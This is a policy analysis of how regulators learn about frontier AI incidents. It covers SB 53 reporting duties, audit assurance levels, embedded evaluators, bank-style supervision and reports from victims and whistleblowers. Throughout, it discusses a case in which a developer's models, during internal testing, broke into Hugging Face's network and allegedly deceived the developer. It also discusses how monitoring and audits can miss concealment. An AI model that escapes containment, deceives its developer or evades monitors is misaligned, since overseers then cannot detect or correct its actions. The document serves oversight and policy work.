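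California is moving towards a wider definition. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the resulting report, published on 16 November, which proposed broader reporting and shortening the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations are not binding unless lawmakers adopt them. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted AI safety legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

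Under the current definition, OpenAI would have owed no report about Hugging Face even if the deadline had been shortened to 48 hours. If the definition were wider, 48 hours would be enough for a developer to report that a model got into another company's network, but probably too little to explain why. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers first file a simple notice where fuller reporting would interfere with the response, then a thorough report once they have resolved the incident or when officials ask for one.

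OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53. Its August proposals would require developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Such monitoring would help developers discover more incidents, but the state would receive few additional reports while the law's definition of a reportable incident stays the same.

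### Quarterly summaries and the public's channel

SB 53 also requires some reporting when no incident has occurred. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They may set another "reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. These summaries may be the only regular information the state receives about internal systems.

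The content of the risk assessment summaries depends on what the developer chose to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law ties reporting to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, a company that assesses less will have less to report. SB 53 only partly addresses this problem. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage the risk from internal use, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer could describe its method accurately and still assess very little. The law also doesn't require the summary to list incidents that fell below the reporting threshold, so an event like the Hugging Face intrusion would appear only if the developer considered it relevant to its assessment.

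Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state can therefore learn of an incident even if the developer does not report it, but reporters must explain why the incident meets the legal definition, which is hard for outsiders. When Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, it could describe what the intruder had done to its systems, but OpenAI did not identify its own models as the cause until five days later. Hugging Face could not have shown that a model had deceived its developer.

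The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. Its annual report will cover the incidents it has reviewed, so a public report it hasn't reviewed will be missing from the published totals. If officials had to at least check whether each public report matched a developer's filing, they could find incidents that a developer had missed or decided not to report.

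Confidentiality limits how others can use all these records. Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see reports about internal use. State officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Arnold and Llerena argue that some state laws make internal-use assessments too hard to share, and give the example of information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" that federal security officials might need.

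### Recorded incidents tested against three regimes

Confidential reports are hard to study from outside, so researchers have turned to public records. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database. They kept cases from 2020 to 2026 and removed those involving malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. They compared these with provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST.

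The comparison was largely automatic. For each provision, software searched the incident's news reports and database fields for signs, such as words about monitoring, notification or recall, that an organisation had done what the provision calls for. The researchers then classed the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence. They describe these labels as indicators, not legal findings.

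In 77.1% of incidents, there was no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. Among incidents serious enough for the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. However, a company's notice to an authority is usually confidential, so a newspaper article would rarely mention it even if the company had filed on time. The EU adopted the Act only in June 2024, so organisations could not have broken it in earlier cases. The figures are therefore better evidence of how little the public can see than of how often companies fail to report.

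Only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%, came to light through an organisation's own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, a public database probably omits many problems that companies found and fixed quietly. In Yan and colleagues' study of production incidents in cloud services, automated monitors detected most of them. The measured share of incidents that companies detect themselves therefore depends heavily on who compiled the list.

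The study found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents complied at least partly with the AI Act's monitoring provision, against 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues present this as a sign that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but they caution that better-run organisations may simply monitor more. More fundamentally, the gap is partly a result of how compliance was measured. One of the two indicators used to code compliance with this provision was how the incident was detected, so an incident found by a company's own monitoring was likely to count as compliant.

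The researchers also classed 47 incidents (9.8%) as non-compliant under at least two regimes. Of the incidents that failed under at least one regime in a pair, between 2.2% and 11.3% failed under both, depending on the pair. The researchers interpret this low overlap as a sign that each regime captures a partly different aspect of accountability.

The overlap for at least one pair may be low simply because the totals differ so much. The AI Act's 77.1% failure rate amounts to about 370 incidents, while only nine failed under the GDPR, because 92.2% of the cases to which it applied lacked enough evidence to judge. Even if all nine had also failed under the AI Act, the overlap would be nine out of 370, or 2.4%. Since no pair scored below 2.2%, at least eight of the nine must have failed under both. So despite the low overlap figure, at most one incident in this sample failed under the GDPR but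 not under the AI Act.

None of this measures how well mandated reporting works for frontier models. The sample covers many kinds of AI system and leaves out deliberate misuse, which is much of what a frontier regulator worries about. A better test would match a regulator's confidential reports with incidents that victims and journalists found independently. California could begin to do this once it has received reports.

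### Narrow duties or a hybrid

Defenders of narrow reporting want a duty that companies can understand and officials can act on. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for concentrating on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms and for following existing standards. Under a narrow duty, each report is likely to matter, and small developers do not need a compliance department to handle close calls. A narrow duty also gives companies less reason to stop looking for problems, since managers who must report every flaw to the government may prefer a smaller safety team.

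The main weakness of the narrow approach is that it gives the regulator little new information. An incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage will be in the news well before a 15-day deadline expires, as Arnold and Llerena in effect point out. The developer's report could still help explain such a disaster, but it would do little to detect one and would come too late to prevent it. The narrow definition also hasn't brought much certainty, since lawyers can argue at length about whether the deception clause covered the one prominent case so far.

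A hybrid scheme sets different reporting rules for different events. Developers must report severe harm quickly. For less severe but clearly recognisable events, such as theft of model weights or entry into a third party's network, they send a short notice or report in periodic batches. Reports of near misses and puzzling behaviour are voluntary, and whoever makes them has legal protection. Arnold and Llerena favour a similar division, with light reporting requirements for a wide range of events and more demanding ones for a narrower set. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem.

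American aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting for decades. Operators must notify federal investigators of accidents, while pilots and controllers can report lesser events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that people report promptly. Removing names would work less well for frontier AI. Thousands of pilots can make the same mistake, but so few companies train frontier models that a detailed description of an escaped agent may identify its developer. Protection for companies that report would therefore have to come mainly from limits on how the state can use their reports. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but its reporting section does not bar officials from using them against the company.

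Purely voluntary reporting also puts companies that disclose incidents at a disadvantage. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, California's attorney general investigated and later sued the company, and members of Congress demanded its records. Those responses may well have been justified, but they could lead a competitor to keep a similar incident secret. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

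A hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting should require developers to report unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, even when nobody gets hurt. Such events are serious and reasonably easy to define, and the victim may hold records that officials can use to check the report. Under voluntary reporting, an honest developer draws scrutiny that its competitors can avoid by staying silent. Requiring every developer to report removes that disadvantage. Near misses suit voluntary reporting better, because usually only the developer knows about them and an authority could rarely prove that one went unreported.

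## Access for outside auditors and government inspectors

In the backup example, the developer's reviewer dismissed the alert, so the company never discovered an incident and had no duty to report one. An outsider with access to the dismissed alerts could open the same file, ask the storage company who owned the account, and reach a different conclusion.

External audit access lets outsiders check records that the developer has already judged harmless. The value of these checks depends on who picks the records, how often the checks happen, and who learns the results.

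### Four arrangements

A private firm can audit a developer periodically, much as accountants audit a company's books. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with some of the access employees have. A government supervisor watches a company continuously and has the legal power to demand documents and question staff. An authority can also test released models itself, which may require little more than an account.

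| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | How often | Who chooses the sample | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic private audit | Safety claims, selected systems, documents and controls | Once, or at fixed intervals | The auditor, within a scope agreed with the company | Usually the company | The company and its board; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, training runs, internal monitoring, staff accounts | Throughout a stay of weeks or months | The evaluator, within the access the company grants | The company or the evaluator's own funders | The company in full, the public with redactions |
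| Government supervision | Any record, meeting or system within the law's scope | Continuously | The supervisor | Taxpayers, or the companies through a levy | The supervisor in full |
| An authority's own tests | The released model's behaviour and its safeguards | Whenever the authority likes | The authority | Taxpayers | The authority, and anyone it chooses to tell |

Regulators depend least on the developer when they run their own tests. EU product law lets national authorities buy samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act extends that law to AI systems. Testers with ordinary accounts can find out whether a model will help plan a cyberattack and whether its filters intervene, but not how other customers have used it.

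Tests of a finished model also miss what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose during an internal test much earlier in development. Some government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models before release, but they generally need the developer's cooperation.

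### What an audit can claim

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an auditor's conclusion. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

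| Level | Duration | Evidence | Example of a claim it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
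| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
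| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several audit teams that share no dependencies | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

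Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026 with some investment, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed technology that did not exist. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

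The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is the important one for a regulator worried about concealment. AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors gather most of their own evidence, but they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Either audit can catch a careless developer, but a dishonest one has a good chance of passing either. A regulator that kept an AAL-1 audit as a backup for mandated incident reports would have two sources that rely on the developer's honesty.

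Even an honest company can mislead auditors if the audit covers too little. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when a conclusion about a whole company rests on one part of it. Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot and correctly finds that it refuses to help hackers. The developer also sells a coding agent with wider permissions, gives one large customer a version with looser filters, and runs an unreleased model on its own servers. The auditor may never have seen the riskiest system. Parts that are safe separately can also cause harm together, as in the backup case, where every command looked ordinary by itself.

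### The chance of finding an incident in a sample

In the earlier example of 10 million monthly sessions, the developer's classifier missed 10 of the 100 incidents. If an auditor looks for them in a random 5% of the unflagged sessions, each missed incident has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the sample has about a 40% chance of containing at least one.

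A 5% sample with no incidents would be weak evidence that the log has none, since a sample of that size would miss all the incidents 60% of the time even if the log contained ten. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, auditors would have to sample about 26% of sessions. Even the 5% sample contains about 500,000 sessions, and reading them at ten minutes each would occupy more than 500 people for a month. Auditors would therefore have to let software do most of the reading. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion did this, delegating much of their analysis to AI agents with, in their own words, "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

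Auditors can improve these odds by choosing where to look. If eight of the ten incidents were among 1 million sessions in which agents connected to outside networks, a sample of 500,000 from that group would have a 99.6% chance of containing at least one of them, and the auditor would read no more sessions than before. Someone has to tell the auditor that this group exists and how to isolate it, which is one reason interviews with engineers matter so much.

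These estimates assume a complete log. If six of the ten incidents happened in accounts with zero data retention, only four are left to find, and the chance that the 5% sample includes at least one drops from 40% to about 19%. The auditor could not tell from the sample that records were missing, because a random draw from an incomplete log looks like a draw from a complete one. The problem is worse if the developer chooses which logs to hand over, since it can leave out those that are embarrassing or hard to extract.

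An auditor can use other records to find out whether sessions are missing from the developer's log. The developer charges customers by the token, so the auditor could compare the tokens on its invoices with the tokens in the log. A large shortfall in the log would show that sessions were missing, but not what happened in them. The auditor could also look for sessions that victims have already reported, or stage a few and check that they appear. Brundage and colleagues want the highest assurance levels to include tools for detecting selective disclosure, such as a full account of what the company's computers were doing.

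### What reports leave out and what visits miss

Auditors can try to defeat a safeguard before any incident has occurred, whereas an incident report depends on somebody noticing an event. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents this way in a pilot in July and August 2026 and found flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not rechecked them.

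Auditors can also dispute a developer's judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Incident reports would not have revealed this disagreement, because nothing had gone wrong.

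Periodic audits can miss changes made between visits. A developer can change a filter's sensitivity, give an agent a new tool or send some users to a different model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a developer accidentally leaves a safeguard off for 30 days, and auditors make one 14-day visit a year. If their timing is unrelated, the visit has only about a 12% chance of overlapping with the lapse.

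A history of configuration changes could reveal the lapse later, but the conversations from that period may be gone. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, an annual auditor can sample only the most recent 8% of the year. An annual audit therefore needs a rule requiring the developer to set aside a random sample of logs every month, under the auditor's control. A regulator could also use these samples to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

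Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a serious incident or major release. They also want each conclusion to include the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

### Powers that exist

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a provider to supply documents and information. If those don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. Depending on what it finds, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A provider that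 refuses access or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident.

The AI Act lets the Commission request information and test models, but it does not station officials permanently inside companies, so the Commission still has to know what to ask for. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so an incident during internal testing of an unreleased model may fall outside these powers.

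Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315, which also requires them to report critical safety incidents. Because the audits are required on a fixed date each year, a company can't decline one in a bad year, as it could under a voluntary scheme. But annual audits have the gaps described above, and a company that knows the date can prepare.

Investigators can compel evidence once they suspect a violation. State attorneys general and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony, and the FTC has opened an inquiry into the AI industry. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant records, which can stop the routine deletion of logs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion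 was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If a court confirms even part of that figure, it will show how much can happen without triggering a mandated report. But an investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong, and its evidence may stay sealed until trial.

No legal power backs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. As National Law Review notes, the accord contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how auditors should test, or whether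 anyone outside the company will see the results. A company could therefore keep all four commitments without a regulator learning of any incidents.

### What embedded evaluators have produced so far

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". By late November, these pledges had led to several agreements but few published findings.

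Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was also working as an evaluator.

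The most substantial results come from a separate METR project at Anthropic, which began before the pledges. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews with staff and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This finding concerns internal development rather than the use of released products, but a regulator could hardly have obtained it from outside.

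Readers of the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of it. METR discloses at the top that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable ground for keeping evidence from competitors, but a poor one for keeping it from a regulator, who could read it in confidence.

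OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

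The pilot's terms leave OpenAI with a great deal of control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. On the scale of assurance levels, six weeks with a handful of models and selected documents is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

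The limits on talking to staff may matter most for finding unreported incidents. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But an engineer who knows that colleagues ignored an incident also knows which log to open, and may not want the company to arrange the meeting.

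In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Both Apollo and Transluce can say publicly where OpenAI's restrictions limited their conclusions, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. That list could be one of the most useful results for a regulator. The European Commission, for instance, could use its own powers to ask for a document that OpenAI had withheld from Transluce.

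### The case for government supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise developers as they supervise banks. The law would bar unsupervised developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. If they found a problem, they could offer informal advice, demand changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

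The argument for supervision is that the most serious incidents may involve internal models, which public complaints and tests of released products rarely cover. Private auditors can get access inside a company, but only on terms it accepts, and an auditor who asks unwelcome questions may not be hired again. A reporting law compels disclosure, but it has to specify in advance what companies must disclose, and companies can organise their work to fall outside the definition. A supervisor can ask unexpected questions, insist on answers, and act on them the same week. Since nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make frontier AI safe, Wills sees an advantage in letting officials build expertise first and impose stricter requirements later if the evidence warrants them.

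Capture is the most serious objection. Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook, and some will hope for a job there at several times their salary. Their discretion makes undue leniency hard to spot. Bank regulators partly address this by rotating staff between companies, making supervisors wait before they can join a company they oversaw, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. These remedies would be harder to apply to frontier AI, because only a few companies work at the frontier and most of the experts have worked for one of them. A second body with its own access, such as an outside auditor who also reports to the legislature, would make capture harder to hide.

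Supervision is also secretive, because companies share more when they trust officials to keep it confidential. The public may never learn what supervisors found or ignored. The files would also attract spies and thieves. Supervisors can reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive material at the company and taking away only their notes. They can publish how many examinations they carried out and how many problems remain unsolved without revealing how any model works. Voluntary audits are hardly more open, as Anthropic's redactions show, and under supervision at least one public body would see the whole record.

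The cost looks manageable. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Placing 20 supervisors at each of five AI developers would cost $40 million a year, assuming $400,000 per person including overheads. An annual levy of $8 million on each company could cover this. Recruiting 100 people who understand frontier models and are willing to work for the government would probably be harder than funding their positions.

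Wills also acknowledges that officials could use their discretion arbitrarily, or that their responsibilities could expand until they neglect the most serious risks. A legislature can limit both dangers by defining which risks supervisors may address, requiring written reasons for their orders and letting companies appeal.

Even with all these safeguards, supervisors would still depend on the company's own records. Twenty people cannot read everything that thousands of employees and millions of sessions produce, so they would rely on company staff to find and organise most of the material. To notice when a file was missing, they would still need random samples, staged tests and, above all, evidence from people outside the company.

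## Reports from outside the developer

A developer controls its own logs but not the records of a company that its agent breaks into. In the backup case, the storage company's access log records the time and source address of the login, whatever the developer's reviewer decided about the alert. Outsiders can therefore give a regulator evidence that the developer cannot suppress. But each sees only part of an incident, and few have any reason to report it to an AI regulator.

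| Who reports | What they can observe | Why they report | Who usually hears first | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | Its own logs, stolen data, losses | Legal duty, need for help | Customers, police, a cyber-security agency | Blames the wrong party, plays down its own weak security |
| User | Harmful answers, personal loss | Anger, hope of compensation | The developer, a lawyer | Leaves out the prompts that led to the answer |
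| Business built on the model | The same failure across many customers | Liability to those customers | The developer's support desk | Blames the model for its own bug |
| Cloud provider | Traffic, rented servers, paying accounts | Complaints about abuse | The customer concerned | Mistakes legitimate automation for an attack |
| Employee | Ignored alerts, internal messages | Conscience, sometimes a grudge | A manager | Knows only one team's part of the story |
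| Journalist | Leaks, court filings, interviews | A publishable story | The public | Repeats one company's statement |
| Outside researcher | Traces on public websites, tests of released models | Publication | The public or the developer | Infers too much from thin traces |
| Another authority | Breach notices, crime and accident reports | Its own legal duties | Its own staff | Passes on victims' mistakes |

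### Notices that go to other authorities

Organisations that suffer a breach often have to report it, but seldom to anyone who oversees AI. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, all 50 US states require companies to notify individuals, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain personal data. Public companies must disclose a cyber-security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. If the storage in the backup case held customers' identity numbers, its owner would probably have to notify someone. If it held only a private company's product designs, the owner might say nothing to protect its reputation.

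Even a complete file of breach notices may not show which breaches involved AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to establish whether AI-enabled breaches at large financial companies were increasing. They used Verizon's annual review, which draws on investigators, police, insurers and others. It recorded 1,300 confirmed breaches in finance and insurance in the year to October 2025, up from 927 a year earlier. But they found no source that sorted the breaches by AI involvement, and they concluded that the public evidence was not enough to answer the question. They suggest that authorities which receive breach notices directly may hold enough data.

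Those authorities could add a question about AI to their forms, but many victims would be unable to answer it. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and only about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. About 62,000 of the complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, so at most about 7% of that group mentioned AI. Some of these scams may not have used AI, but a victim who was fooled by a cloned voice may still believe it was real.

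Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. At that rate, about 48 of every 1,000 people who lost money to AI-assisted scams would complain, and perhaps three would mention AI. An AI regulator that waited for complaints naming a model might receive none.

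Cloud providers can notice incidents that no victim has reported. A provider may see one of its servers suddenly contact hundreds of other machines, and it knows which account pays for that server, though encryption often hides what the server is sending. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, and nobody sees them all. A cloud provider would normally raise the problem with its customer, who may be responsible for it. The cloud providers Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they may hesitate to publicise a failure. A regulator that wants this evidence probably needs a legal power to request it.

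### From an intrusion to a model

The storage company can see that somebody broke in, but a reasonable investigator reading its log would suspect the wrong culprit. The agent's commands ran on the software firm's server and used a valid password, so they would look like the work of a dishonest employee of that firm or a thief who had taken over the server.

To identify the model, the investigator has to trace the address to the software firm, persuade the firm to check what its agent was doing, and learn from the firm or its reseller which developer supplied the model. Suppose the storage company notices the intrusion after 12 days, and the firm and the reseller then take 10 days each to reply. By then 32 days have passed, and a developer that keeps its logs for 30 days has deleted its record of the session.

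A regulator could save time by contacting all the major developers on day 12. It would ask each to preserve its logs and search them for the storage account's address, which should appear in the commands the model wrote. The search would fail if the customer had a zero-retention agreement or was running an open-weight model on its own machines.

Technical clues at the victim's end are weaker. Thousands of login attempts a minute suggest automation, but ordinary hacking software is just as fast. An attacker can also leave comments in the style of a particular chatbot to shift the blame. Outsiders can thus detect an incident independently of the developer and still depend on it to identify the source. For example, Hugging Face detected the intrusion from OpenAI's internal test, but it was OpenAI that traced the intrusion to its own models.

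CNA reports that outside researchers have identified further incidents since July that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents. Traces on public websites may justify such an allegation, but the proof is usually in the developer's logs. A regulator can ask the researchers for their raw evidence, including exact times, and compare it with those logs. This check also helps identify false reports, such as a competitor's invented breach or a company's attempt to blame an AI agent for an employee's mistake.

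### Complaints from users and businesses

The European Union has opened its own routes for complaints about AI. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only to allege an infringement involving AI systems that the Commission's AI Office alone supervises. A user who received a dangerous answer must therefore work out which authority supervises the product and how the product may have broken the law. Complainants also have to give their names, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

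The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate route for businesses that build products on another company's general-purpose model. They can allege that the provider failed in its duties, such as reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cyber-security. Such a business might notice the same fault among dozens of customers who don't know about each other. But it can't complain anonymously, and it may depend on the provider for its whole product.

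For some harms, complaints will never give a useful count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million US conversations. They based this on figures from OpenAI and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The estimate may be much too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations. But even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 such conversations, while they found only six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AI Incident Database for that year. People in crisis rarely file complaints, and relatives may find the conversation only after a death. Developers' own records are a better source for these harms, despite their weaknesses.

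### Employees who report wrongdoing

An employee may know about incidents that left no trace outside the company. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who told the FTC and Microsoft's board in 2024 that the company's image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. Microsoft allegedly continued to market it without significant changes.

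SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. That office may not know that an employee has contradicted a developer's filing unless the attorney general's staff share what they learn.

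Employees who are not "covered employees" under SB 53 are protected when they report violations of the law, but not when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California Assembly analysis, even though contractors who test models or label conversations may be among the first to see misuse.

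The law's narrow definition of an incident weakens this protection too. Suppose an engineer who is not a covered employee learns that an agent entered another company's network and that nobody was hurt. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the event, so the engineer has no reporting violation to disclose. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer if they reasonably believed that the intrusion violated another statute. But the engineer would need legal advice to know that, and many people would keep quiet instead.

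Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates, and officers and directors receive summaries every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that a summary does not go to any officer or director whom the employee has accused. This channel may get a problem fixed, but it does not give the state any information.

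California's whistleblower law lets covered employees sue employers that retaliate. Once the employee has shown a violation on the balance of probabilities, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Khalid (2026) reports in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* that internet freedom advocates consider the law too diluted to protect whistleblowers effectively.

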